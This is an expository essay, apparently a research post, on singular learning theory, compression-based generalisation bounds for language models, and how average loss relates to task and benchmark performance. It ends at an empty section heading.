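By the end of the exchange, they disagreed much less than the title of Skalse's post suggests. Skalse said Murfet's second question was exactly his criticism, and that reducing it to λ and ν was a real step. He called his polynomial example pathological and said low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. He also expected the theory to help with sudden changes during training. Murfet accepted that some introductory posts had let readers believe the theory explained more than it does. He said the theory's value so far was in understanding transitions and the structure that forms in them.

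They still differed on where to look for an explanation. Skalse thinks the theory is unnecessary once we assume that low λ is linked to simple functions, because the map from weights to functions can explain generalisation directly.

### How many weights give each function

Skalse's explanation has two parts. The first is that if we choose a neural network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. The second is that training with SGD is roughly like choosing at random among the weights that fit the data. For this he relies on work such as a study he co-wrote with Mingard and others.

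*My impression of singular learning theory*, a forum post, gives a similar account for weights with finite precision, in which a function's complexity is minus the logarithm of the share of weight settings that produce it. For example, if a network predicts a·b·x, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 15, there are 256 possible settings.

| Function | Settings | Complexity in bits |
|---|---|---|
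| 0 | 31 | 3.0 |
| 12x | 6 | 5.4 |
| 13x | 2 | 7.0 |
| x | 1 | 8.0 |
| 225x | 1 | 8.0 |

The zero function is the simplest, as we would hope. But 12x counts as simpler than x, because 12 can be written as a product in more ways, and x and 225x count as equally complex.

Only half of the pattern that Skalse describes can be proved. Given the map, each function can be encoded in −log₂ P bits, where P is the function's share of the settings. Adding a program of c bits for the map makes the description complete, so K is at most c − log₂ P, and P is at most 2^(c − K). A complex function therefore can't have a large share unless the map is complicated, but a simple function can have a tiny share, as x does in the table.

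One commenter on Skalse's post used this argument to show that his explanation is also incomplete. The limit holds for polynomial models too, and they often generalise badly. A complete explanation would have to cover why neural networks give large shares to so many of the simple functions that people care about. Louis (2025) raises much the same question in lecture slides, comparing polynomial fits with fully connected networks 1,000 neurons wide. But polynomials may be a poor contrast. Another commenter noted that polynomial regression often improves as terms are added beyond the number needed to fit the data, and Wilson's polynomial of degree 150 does well with a suitable penalty.

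### How the two measures are related

The share of weights and the learning coefficient describe the same volume. Taking the logarithm of the volume law, and leaving out the multiplicity, gives

−log V(ε) ≈ λ log(1/ε) − log c.

Skalse's measure corresponds to the left side at some realistic tolerance, while λ is only the rate at which the left side grows as the tolerance shrinks. With little data, the constant factor in the volume can matter more than λ. Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and a volume of e^(−200) · ε¹⁰, while another has λ = 30 and a volume of ε³⁰. At ε = 1/n, the solution with the higher λ has more volume until n reaches about 22,000. Explaining generalisation from little data therefore requires the constant as well as λ.

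The exact value of λ may not distinguish between functions. If small imperfections remove most singularities in real networks, as Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, λ is nearly the same for every function, although the volumes at a realistic tolerance can still be very different. *My impression of singular learning theory* makes the related argument that the limit of infinitely fine detail can't be essential to generalisation, because engineers have been using less and less precise weights without losing it.

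In neural networks, there is reason to expect simple functions to be more degenerate. One commenter gave the example of a ReLU network with one input, whose output is a chain of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide without changing the function, so a function with fewer bends leaves more joints free to slide. In Skalse's polynomial model, by contrast, every function has the same kind of freedom. Another commenter argued that if a network of three neurons generated the data, a network of four has a spare neuron and so more freedom. Skalse answered that this explains generalisation only if small networks describe the real world well.

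In the discussion of *Simple versus short*, a reader points out that degeneracy can come from error correction as well as simplicity, because a network that corrects its own errors can become insensitive to changes in its weights. For instance, a later layer may write less of some quantity when an earlier layer has already written enough. If the correction turns an error of size e into one of size e², a loss of e² becomes e⁴ and the contribution to λ falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The correction mechanism makes the network more complicated to describe, but the network's λ can still fall if the mechanism adds less to λ than it removes.

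### Evidence from transformers

A theorem could link Kolmogorov complexity to λ for transformers by showing that functions with short programs fill a large volume of a transformer's weight space. Experiments could also link them by showing that λ rises with program length for functions whose shortest programs are roughly known. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proves that asymptotically optimal codes exist, but this result provides neither link. Engineers could train a transformer to minimise such a code length, but the proof doesn't show that ordinary training minimises it or that λ measures it.

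Mingard and colleagues' counts support Skalse's account, but not for transformers, so Carroll and colleagues' experiments are more relevant. A longer list of regression rules takes more bits to describe, so if λ follows description length, it should be higher in transformers that memorised more rules. Their estimates match this prediction only up to 32 rules. The temporary ridge regression phase in the same networks also fits a preference for simple functions.

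Other results suggest that networks don't prefer short programs as such. Rule 54 is short, but Finzi and colleagues' networks were slow to learn to predict 48 updates of it directly. A program can apply the rule 48 times with a loop, while a network with a fixed number of layers has to fit the computation into those layers. If transformers have a bias towards simplicity, it is probably towards functions that are simple for a transformer to compute, which is closer to Murfet's relative notion of simplicity than to Kolmogorov's.

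Morris and colleagues' random sequences would allow a cleaner test, because researchers can measure how many bits a transformer has memorised from them. They could train copies of one transformer on different amounts of random data and check whether the estimated λ rises with the number of bits memorised. They could then train other copies on sequences that look random but come from a short rule the transformer can learn. If λ measures simplicity, it should be much lower for copies that learned the rule than for copies that memorised equally long random sequences.

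## Generalisation guarantees from compressed models

If a trained network has a short code, a theorem bounds how far its population loss can exceed its training loss. The bound holds regardless of why the code is short, so it doesn't depend on the disputed link between λ and simplicity.

### The code-length bound

Suppose the loss on any item lies in a range of width Δ, and we choose a model before seeing any data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, then implies that the model's population loss exceeds its average loss on n independent items by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²/Δ²). With 10 million items, we can be 99% sure that the excess is below 0.0005Δ.

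But nobody chooses a trained model in advance. Training picks it because it does well on these particular items, so its training loss may be low partly by luck. The proof gets around this by covering every model that training could have picked:

1. Before seeing the data, fix a code that gives each possible model its own string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. Let K be the length of a model's string.
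2. Allow each model a failure probability of δ·2^(−K). For any such code, the numbers 2^(−K) add up to at most one, so the probability that the limit fails for any model is at most δ.
3. For each model, set exp(−2nt²/Δ²) equal to δ·2^(−K) and solve for t.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model then satisfies

population loss ≤ training loss + Δ · √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Suppose n is 10 million documents. A model with a code of 1 million bits has a penalty of about 0.19Δ. A model with 124 million weights, stored at 16 bits each, has a penalty of about 8.3Δ. The loss can't vary by more than Δ, so the second bound guarantees nothing. The penalty is below Δ only if the code takes less than about 2.9 bits per document.

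Unlike a count of weights, this bound can differ between the two networks in the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues. A network that has memorised the 50,000 random labels needs a code of about 166,000 bits, which makes its penalty 1.07Δ. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for this network, which is correct. The network trained on true labels could have a much shorter code.

Testing on held-out text is a better way to find out how well a particular model does. The model is fixed before the test, so the term with K disappears. The code-length bound is useful instead for checking whether a short code is enough to explain low loss on new data.

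### The first bounds for language models

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) obtained the first non-vacuous generalisation bounds for language models, meaning bounds that guarantee better performance than random guessing. Because the tokens in a document depend on one another, they treated each document as one item and used its average loss per token.

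The loss also has no upper limit, since a model can give the right token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. They solved this by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) · model's probability + α/V.

No token then has a probability below α/V, so the loss is at most log₂(V/α). With 50,000 tokens and α = 0.01, the maximum is 22.3 bits, and smoothing never raises the loss on a token by more than 0.015 bits. A larger α narrows the range of possible losses but makes the predictions worse. They tried several values and counted the bits needed to state which one they used.

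The hardest part was getting a short enough code. They used a method called SubLoRA, which restricts the weights during training:

1. Generate the starting weights from a random seed, which takes very few bits to send.
2. Allow each chosen weight matrix to change only by the product of two thin matrices. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while two thin matrices of width 4 have 6,144 in total.
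3. Compute all the entries of the thin matrices from a shorter list of numbers, using a fixed random projection. The lists they tried had between 5,000 and 200,000 numbers.
4. Near the end of training, round these numbers to 11 or 17 levels and compress them with arithmetic coding.

A list of 50,000 numbers, each taking one of 11 values, needs at most about 173,000 bits, or 22 kilobytes. The table gives the results in bits per token for GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million weights, trained on a collection of web pages, OpenWebText. Guessing each token uniformly at random gives 15.62 bits.

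| Training method | Guaranteed loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Thin matrices only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random projection only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The SubLoRA model has the best guarantee but predicts text far worse than the ordinary model. It still learned something from word order. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens in each training sequence, the bounds got worse, and the bound on how often the model's top guess is wrong became vacuous.

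They repeated the experiment with models of up to 849 million weights and got bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, all slightly better than for the smallest model. They take this to disprove the claim that larger language models are just better at repeating their training data. I don't think it does. The length of a SubLoRA code depends on the length of the list, not the size of the network, and a model described in tens of kilobytes can't memorise much. An ordinary model with the same number of weights could still memorise a great deal.

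Lotfi and colleagues also computed bounds for GPT-2 fine-tuned on two yes-or-no language tasks. Starting from pretrained weights, the bounds guaranteed error rates of at most 35.27% and 38.89%. Starting from random weights, they were 71.72% and 53.42%, both above the 50% expected from random guessing. If the pretrained weights were fixed before the task's data arrived, they add nothing to K, so the code only has to describe how fine-tuning changed them. These bounds apply to performance on a specific task, but only for new examples from the same distribution as the task's training examples.

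### Counting tokens instead of documents

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) proved a bound in which the sample size n is the number of tokens, even though tokens are not independent. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens, many more than it has documents.

For a fixed model, the expected loss at position i is the average loss over every token that could appear there, weighted by the tokens' true probabilities given the preceding text. Let Zᵢ be the expected loss minus the actual loss. Zᵢ is zero on average whatever the preceding text is, so the running total of the Zᵢ is a martingale, like a gambler's total winnings in a fair game where each stake can depend on earlier results. Azuma's inequality bounds this total as Hoeffding's inequality bounds a sum of independent quantities, and the rest of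 the proof stays the same. With 9 billion tokens, the penalty for 124 million weights at 16 bits falls from 8.3Δ to 0.28Δ.

However, this theorem doesn't bound the population loss. It bounds

(1/n) · Σ E[ loss on Xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ ],

where x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ is the text that actually came before position i in the training data, and Xᵢ is a fresh draw of the next token. Suppose the training text contains "The cat sat on the mat". The bound covers the loss if we keep "The cat sat on the" and draw a new last word, which might be "sofa". It doesn't cover the loss after "The dog lay under the" if that context never occurred in training.

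How much this matters depends on how predictable the text is. Memorising the training token is enough when only one token could come next, because a new draw would always match it, but it isn't enough when many could. Lotfi and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B as a stand-in for the true distribution and found that the next token is often quite uncertain, even late in a text.

They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of four sizes and found correlations of 97.9% and 99.1% with two measures of performance on other datasets. With only four models, almost anything that improves steadily with size would correlate this well. The bounds get worse with size, as the next table shows in bits per token. Guessing gives about 15 bits per token.

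| Model | Text | Guaranteed loss | Guaranteed error of top guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M weights | OpenWebText | 7.61 | 74.82% |
| GPT-2, 355M | OpenWebText | 8.50 | 79.19% |
| GPT-2, 774M | OpenWebText | 10.47 | 89.50% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Amber | 4.28 | 47.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Amber | 4.51 | 47.85% |
| LLaMA2-70B | Amber | 6.39 | 58.26% |

For Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the penalty at 2 bits per weight is 0.06Δ for a model with 7 billion weights and 0.20Δ for one with 70 billion. The largest model predicts text best, but its lower training loss doesn't make up for the larger penalty from its longer code.

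To see what a bound of 7.6 bits means, Lotfi and colleagues compared GPT-2 with Markov chains, which are tables of how often each token follows each short sequence. They also trained versions of GPT-2 that could see only the last few tokens.

| Tokens of context | GPT-2 bound | Markov chain bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | not tested |

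No Markov chain has a bound below 10.5 bits, because longer contexts need much larger tables. Lotfi and colleagues attribute the transformer's tighter bound to its ability to use long-range patterns. But GPT-2 already has a bound of 7.9 bits with only four tokens of context, so most of the guarantee comes from very short patterns. An induction head that copies a name from a hundred tokens earlier could contribute only to the last 0.3 bits.

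In some applications, the bounded quantity is close to what people need. Biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence and change single amino acids, so the contexts come from existing data. For a model with 94 million weights trained on antibody sequences, the bound was 1.62 bits, compared with 4.86 bits for guessing.

### Which model the guarantee covers

One objection to the first bounds is that they cover the compressed model, while people use the ordinary one. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledged that their compressed model, SubLoRA, often wrote ungrammatical text. The ordinary GPT-2 writes reasonable sentences, but its guarantee was 70.76 bits, which is too weak to explain its success.

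Counting tokens largely answers this objection because it allows a longer code, so researchers can train a model in the usual way and round its weights afterwards. The bound of 7.61 bits in the table is for a GPT-2 model compressed this way, and Lotfi and colleagues report that it writes high-quality text. Training with a less restrictive kind of structured matrix gave almost the same bound, 7.65 bits, while adding SubLoRA's random projection made the bounds worse. For LLaMA2, the team used publicly available versions rounded to 2 bits per weight.

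Compression can remove some abilities before others. In one experiment, GPT-2 models were trained on number sequences generated by short formulas and on random sequences of the same numbers. As their weights were rounded more and more coarsely, the models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences much sooner. A compressed language model may similarly keep general patterns while losing memorised facts.

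The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed predictions. If α is 0.1, the smoothed model would generate a completely random token about one time in ten. People would use the unsmoothed model instead, but the theorem doesn't limit its loss, because a single token with a probability near zero could raise the loss by any amount. Lotfi and colleagues reduced how much smoothing worsens the predictions by having the network output a separate α for each token.

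### Bounds that tighten with scale

For a given amount of compute, a language model reaches its lowest loss with roughly 20 training tokens per weight. If engineers follow this rule and each weight takes b bits, the model's code takes b/20 bits per training token at every model size. The penalty in the earlier bounds would then stay about the same as models grow.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved this with a sharper inequality. Azuma's inequality uses only the range of the loss, but theirs also uses how much the loss varies in practice. Write C for K ln 2 / n, leaving out a negligible term for the failure probability. Their penalty, in nats, is

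C · ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding gap.

Here Σ measures how far the loss on each token tends to be from the average loss that the model's own probabilities imply at that position. The term √(2C) accounts for smoothing, and the rounding gap is the increase in training loss from rounding the weights. The main improvement is that ln V, which is large, is now multiplied by C, which is small. With 3 bits per weight, C is about 0.10 and √C about 0.32. For a vocabulary of 50,000, Finzi and colleagues estimate the four terms at roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, or 1.8 nats in total. The earlier formula would give about 3 nats for a typical amount of smoothing.

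They evaluated the bound on Pythia models, using checkpoints with about 20 tokens per weight and rounding the weights to 4 bits. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because the rounding failed. The bound improved with size, but the two largest terms of the penalty, C · ln V and √(2C), did not. At 4 bits, they add up to about 2.0 nats for every model. According to their fitted curve, Σ falls from about 0.75 at 70 million weights to 0.31 at 6.9 billion, which lowers the penalty by only 0.16 nats. The rounding gap also shrinks a little. So the guaranteed gap between population and training loss gets smaller, as the title says, but most of the improvement in the bound probably comes from the lower training loss.

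The penalty approaches zero only if the code grows more slowly than the data. Finzi and colleagues argue that it does, using the area between the online loss curve and the final loss to estimate the number of bits in the model. For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights. In the models they measured, it was still larger than the length of a code with 4 bits per weight. By extrapolation, it would become smaller at around 20 to 30 billion weights.

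This is less solid than the rest of the paper, because the area need not equal the length of any real code. The predicted improvement is also slow. The smoothing term, which eventually dominates, shrinks as D^(−0.185), where D is the number of training tokens, so halving it takes about 42 times as much data. Finzi and colleagues suspect that handling the unbounded loss better would remove this term.

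Qiu and colleagues' requential code fixes the first problem because it has a valid length, which they put into the same bound in 2026. With the training set fixed at 2 billion tokens of OpenWebText, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per token as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights, while bounds based on rounding the weights of an ordinary model got worse. When they also increased the data to keep 20 tokens per weight, the guaranteed gap fell to 0.26 nats for the largest model. These figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the tokens are presumably much shorter than those of GPT-2, which had a held-out loss of 3.01 nats on the same text. But they do show a guarantee improving with scale in measured models rather than by extrapolation.

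*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts concepts instead of the bits in the weights. If a simplified version of the model uses P concepts from a list of m, the logarithm of the number of choices is at most P · ln(em/P). For 1,000 concepts from a list of 100,000, this is about 5,600 nats, compared with 693,000 nats for a code of 1 million bits. The bound also includes terms for the accuracy lost in the simplification. The count is valid only if the list of concepts and everything else in the simplified model are fixed independently of the sample, so it leaves out much of what a complete code would describe.

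None of these results explains why trained networks have short codes. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own argument, noting that the area under the loss curve is small because of how the loss falls during training, and that in principle it could have fallen differently.

### A bound for shifted data

All these guarantees assume that the test data come from the training distribution. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) drops that assumption by studying a Bayesian learner. It starts from Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of Bayesian learning in which the hypotheses are computer programs.

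When all programs of length T bits have equal prior probability, a prediction rule that needs only K bits gets at least 2^(−K) of the total, because the remaining T − K bits can be anything. Short rules therefore get a large share without any explicit preference for them, much as degenerate solutions fill a large volume of weight space.

The learner averages the programs' predictions in the usual Bayesian way. The probability it gives to a whole sequence of labels is at least the rule's share times the probability the rule gives to that sequence. Taking minus the logarithm, we get

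learner's total loss ≤ rule's total loss + K bits.

This holds for any sequence of inputs, including one that switches from outdoor to indoor photographs halfway through. Solomonoff induction isn't computable, but Bushnaq shows that the same bound holds if the programs have limited time and memory, as long as the rule can run within those limits.

He then replaces the programs with the weights of a network that predicts yes-or-no labels, using a uniform prior over a box in weight space. For any weights w\* in the box and any tolerance ε, the learner's total expected loss on N items is at most

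total expected loss of w\* + S(w\*, ε) + Nε.

Here S(w\*, ε) is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the box in which the weights give the same log-probabilities as w\*, to within ε bits, on every possible input. If S is 1 million bits and ε is 0.001, the learner's average loss over 100 million items is at most 0.011 bits per item higher than that of w\*.

S resembles −log V(ε), the quantity behind the learning coefficient, but S requires a match in the worst case, while the volume law requires one only on average over the training distribution. Suppose a weight between −1 and 1 has no effect on outdoor photographs but shifts the log-probabilities on indoor ones by its own value in bits. If the training data contain only outdoor photographs, the weight can take any value and adds nothing to λ. S still requires a match on indoor photographs. Matching w\* there to within 0.001 bits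 takes about 10 bits for this weight, so 100,000 such weights would add about a million bits to S.

Bushnaq points out that we can lower S by excluding inputs that the model will never receive, such as images above a certain brightness. This requires knowing in advance which inputs those are. He also asks whether SGLD could estimate S. This looks difficult, because the usual estimator averages the loss over a sample of data, while S depends on the worst input, which may not be in the sample.

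The bound is also limited because it applies to a learner that keeps learning from the shifted data. In the bracket task from Wang and Murfet's experiment, checking the nesting and comparing the totals give the same answers on all the training data. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with a probability of 1/1,000 for the nesting rule and 999/1,000 for the totals rule. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so training doesn't change these probabilities. On the first sequence where the rules disagree, the learner gives the right answer a probability of 1/1,000, a log loss of about 10 bits. It then sees the right answer, discards the totals rule and makes no more mistakes.

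If the same learner stopped updating after training, it would make this mistake on every such sequence. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so even a small S wouldn't guarantee a low error rate on shifted data. Like the λ/n formula, the bound applies to a Bayesian average, not a single trained network.

### The unproven conjectures

Bushnaq would like to show that learning with networks is almost the same as learning with programs. His first conjecture is that a learner using programs can predict as well as any network, apart from a penalty for describing the network's weights and architecture. He thinks something like this is true because a program can simulate a network.

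The second conjecture is that a learner using networks can predict as well as any efficient program, with an extra loss equal to the program's length plus a fixed number of bits for the architecture. This would provide the missing link between short programs and large volumes in weight space. Bushnaq expects the conjecture to be false in general, because his definition of a network includes polynomials, which he doubts behave like programs. It might hold for architectures that can simulate a computer with limited memory, such as recurrent networks, which update a stored state at each step, or transformers that write out intermediate steps.

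He tried to prove it for such transformers but didn't succeed. In the comments on *From SLT to AIT*, he explains that a short program leaves some neurons unused, and that the proof needs their weights to be completely free. A very negative bias can switch a ReLU neuron off, after which its other weights can take almost any value. But the bias is then no longer free, and the other weights can't be large enough to switch the neuron back on. Because of these restrictions, his attempts gave a bound in which the program's length is multiplied by a factor greater than one. Such a theorem would still show that short programs get a larger guaranteed share of weight space than long ones, but he hasn't published a proof, and he says he hasn't tried recurrent networks.

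## From average loss to behaviour on a particular task

The guarantees for trained language models bound the average loss over many kinds of text, but people usually want to know about one ability, such as whether a model can add two numbers. How much we can infer about that ability from the average depends mostly on how common the task is in that text.

### Rare tasks and the average

Let f be the share of tokens that belong to a task, and let the excess loss be the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that of the true distribution. Then

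average excess loss = f · (excess loss on the task) + (1 − f) · (excess loss on everything else).

Both excess losses on the right are averages of KL divergences, so neither can be negative.

If f is 1/100,000, as in the earlier addition example, an excess loss of 10 nats on each of the task's tokens raises the average loss by only 0.0001 nats. Two models can therefore have average losses that agree to three decimal places even though only one of them can do the task.

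Conversely, an average excess of at most 0.2 nats guarantees only that the task's excess is at most 0.2/f, or 20,000 nats. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so this limit doesn't rule out any realistic failure. The table repeats this calculation for more common tasks, assuming that each question has one right answer.

| Task's share of tokens | Limit on task's excess if average excess is 0.2 nats | Average excess needed to rule out uniform guessing |
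|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2 nats | 1.1 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 nats | 0.011 nats |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 nats | 0.00011 nats |

We would need an average excess loss below about 0.000001 nats to guarantee that a model assigns a probability of about 0.9 to the right answers on the rarest task. Nobody can check whether a model meets this bound on natural text, because nobody knows the text's entropy.

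These are worst cases. A model with a lower average loss has usually learned more of everything, and rare tasks can share mechanisms with common ones. An induction head that helps predict names also helps copy a serial number. But this depends on how networks learn and doesn't follow from the average loss.

### From loss to success

Even if we know the loss on the task itself, we still have to convert it into a success rate. If a model answers by sampling from its probabilities, the chance of a fully correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a ten-token answer, that chance is 0.35 if each token has a probability of 0.9, and 0.60 if each has a probability of 0.95.

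| Probability of each token | Loss per token (nats) | 10-token answer correct | 50-token answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 90% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 99% | 95% |

A steady fall in loss can look like a sudden new ability on a test with long answers. If the probability a model gives each correct token rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the loss falls by only 0.04 nats per token, but the success rate on 50-token answers goes from 8% to 61%.

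If models always pick their most probable token instead, one with a lower loss can even score lower. Suppose model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and spreads the rest over many wrong ones, so it is always right and has a loss of 0.92 nats. Model B gives the right answer 0.45 and a single wrong answer 0.55. It is always wrong, even though its loss is only 0.80 nats.

If a model's loss on a task's answers is low enough, it must get most questions from the same source right. A model that always picks the most probable token can go wrong only if some token of the right answer has a probability of 1/2 or less, which makes its loss on the whole answer at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the average loss per answer is 0.07 nats, at most about 10% of answers can be wrong. However, a low average loss over all text doesn't guarantee a low loss on those answers.

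Scores can also mislead when a question has several acceptable answers. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Pythia-1B had to close nested brackets of four types and was correct only 59.5% of the time. But 77% of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal at that point too. When the researchers compared only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

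### Predicting benchmark scores

Researchers might want a measurement like the average loss to predict a model's score on a known test, detect changes in the model, or show how it will act on unfamiliar inputs. Average loss has its best record in predicting scores.

The best-known evidence comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024). In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, they compared how well 31 public models compressed recent text with how well those models did on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured compression in bits per character because models with different vocabularies split the same text into different numbers of tokens. They left out the bits needed to store the weights, so their result concerns the loss, not the total description length.

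The average score fell almost linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.93. The root-mean-square distance of scores from the line was 3.1 percentage points. The relation also held for most individual benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Text compressed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | web pages | −0.951 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | web pages | −0.881 |
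| MMLU (exam questions) | web pages | −0.890 |
| MMLU | textbooks | −0.930 |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | mostly Python code | −0.946 |

These correlations are high for such noisy tests, and the models came from many organisations with different training data. Still, only 19 of the 31 were general-purpose models with scores on all the benchmarks. If the errors are independent, two models that compress equally well would typically differ by about 4 points, which is enough to change their order on a leaderboard.

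The text also has to resemble the task. The correlation became much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. This fits the arithmetic above, since the tokens that matter for a task count for more in the average loss on text close to that task.

Three models from the Qwen family did better at mathematics than their compression of ordinary text predicted. Huang and colleagues found signs that some of the benchmark problems were in these models' training data, and left the models out of the fit. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure general ability, but compression was still a poor predictor of these models' actual scores.

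Larger models with more training usually have both lower losses and higher scores, but this correlation between models doesn't show that every way of lowering the loss will raise the scores. Fine-tuning for conversation can break this pattern, because it teaches a model to answer questions instead of continuing arbitrary text. Lotfi and colleagues found that the chat versions of LLaMA2 had worse guarantees for next-token loss than the original versions, although people choose the chat versions for answering questions. Huang and colleagues tested only models without this extra training, and they warn that their result may not hold for poorly trained models or for tasks with long inputs.

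### Later tests of the relation

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison for newer coding models and at first found no clear relation. Some models failed for reasons unrelated to programming. For example, StarCoder2-3B returned 136 empty answers on one set of Python problems, but only one after brief extra training on the expected format.

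They gave every model this extra training and tested it on several languages and kinds of task. The logarithm of the average score fell linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.956. They report an error of 0.057 for this fit and 0.115 for a linear fit to the raw scores. The two errors may not be comparable, because the first seems to be on a logarithmic scale.

If a model samples an answer of n tokens, the logarithm of its success rate is −n times the average loss per token. We would therefore expect a logarithmic relation if the loss on answers rises and falls with the loss on ordinary code, which is plausible for programming tests. Over a narrow range this curve looks straight, so Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies covered only part of it.

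Their results for single tasks were less regular. The fit was poor for SQL, a database language, and for repairing faulty code. On one benchmark covering many languages, a model with 1.5 billion weights beat one with 8 billion from the same family, entirely because of its results in C and C++.

Averaging hides many such irregularities. If scores on single benchmarks stray from a trend by 6 points, independently of one another, the average of 12 strays by only 1.7 points. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks individually, using results from an earlier study of models of different sizes, to see whether performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. It did on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

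This doesn't mean that loss is irrelevant to 61% of tasks. We would expect a sudden jump on a test with long answers, and some of the other failures come from how the experiments were set up. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but a group with a wider range of losses did show one. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in one study and improved smoothly in another that used different prompts and a different number of answer choices.

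The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. When loss was measured on web pages, models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve relating loss to performance on HellaSwag. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models did much better on HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better. A model can presumably get better at predicting code without getting better at conversation.

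Holding the training data fixed removes this last problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same perplexity (the exponential of the loss). The finding held across model sizes, training settings, architectures and even tokenizers. The 2026 paper calls this the perplexity-capability correspondence and relies on it to choose between transformer designs using small models, but assumes it without proof.

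The correspondence is plausible if networks trained on the same text learn its regularities in roughly the same order. Hoogland and colleagues' language models, for instance, went through the same first four stages with every random seed. But such an order is only typical of ordinary training, and two kinds of experiment show how it can fail to hold.

### Equal accuracy on familiar sentences

The first kind of experiment tests the same models on data that differs from their training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training examples from the MNLI dataset. They differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

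They then tested the copies on HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up only of its words. This works for many ordinary examples, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives the accuracy of the 100 copies.

| Test sentences | Lowest | Highest | Average |
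|---|---|---|---|
| New MNLI examples | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, word overlap gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| HANS, word overlap gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| – with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Guessing gives 50% on HANS. On MNLI, pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average, and all 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples. The copies look nearly interchangeable from the MNLI results alone.

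The rare-task arithmetic explains how the copies could look so alike. Suppose sentences with the subject and object swapped made up one in 1,000 MNLI examples. Increasing accuracy on them from 0% to 66% would raise overall accuracy by only 0.07 points, far less than the 1.2-point gap between the best and worst copies.

McCoy and colleagues compared accuracies, so their copies of BERT may have had different losses. Today's models are also much larger, and few are classifiers trained on one dataset. The experiment still shows that random choices in training can decide which of several adequate rules a network learns. In 2026, Wang and Murfet used the same kind of ambiguity when they steered small transformers between two rules for classifying brackets.

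McCoy and colleagues suspected that the loss has many local minima that are equally easy to reach, and later work supports this. Two solutions are mode-connected if a path between them keeps the loss low throughout. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that sorting the 100 copies by mode connectivity gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their results on the overlap examples. So the difference in behaviour corresponded to a difference in the geometry of the loss.

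### Equal loss and different internal vectors

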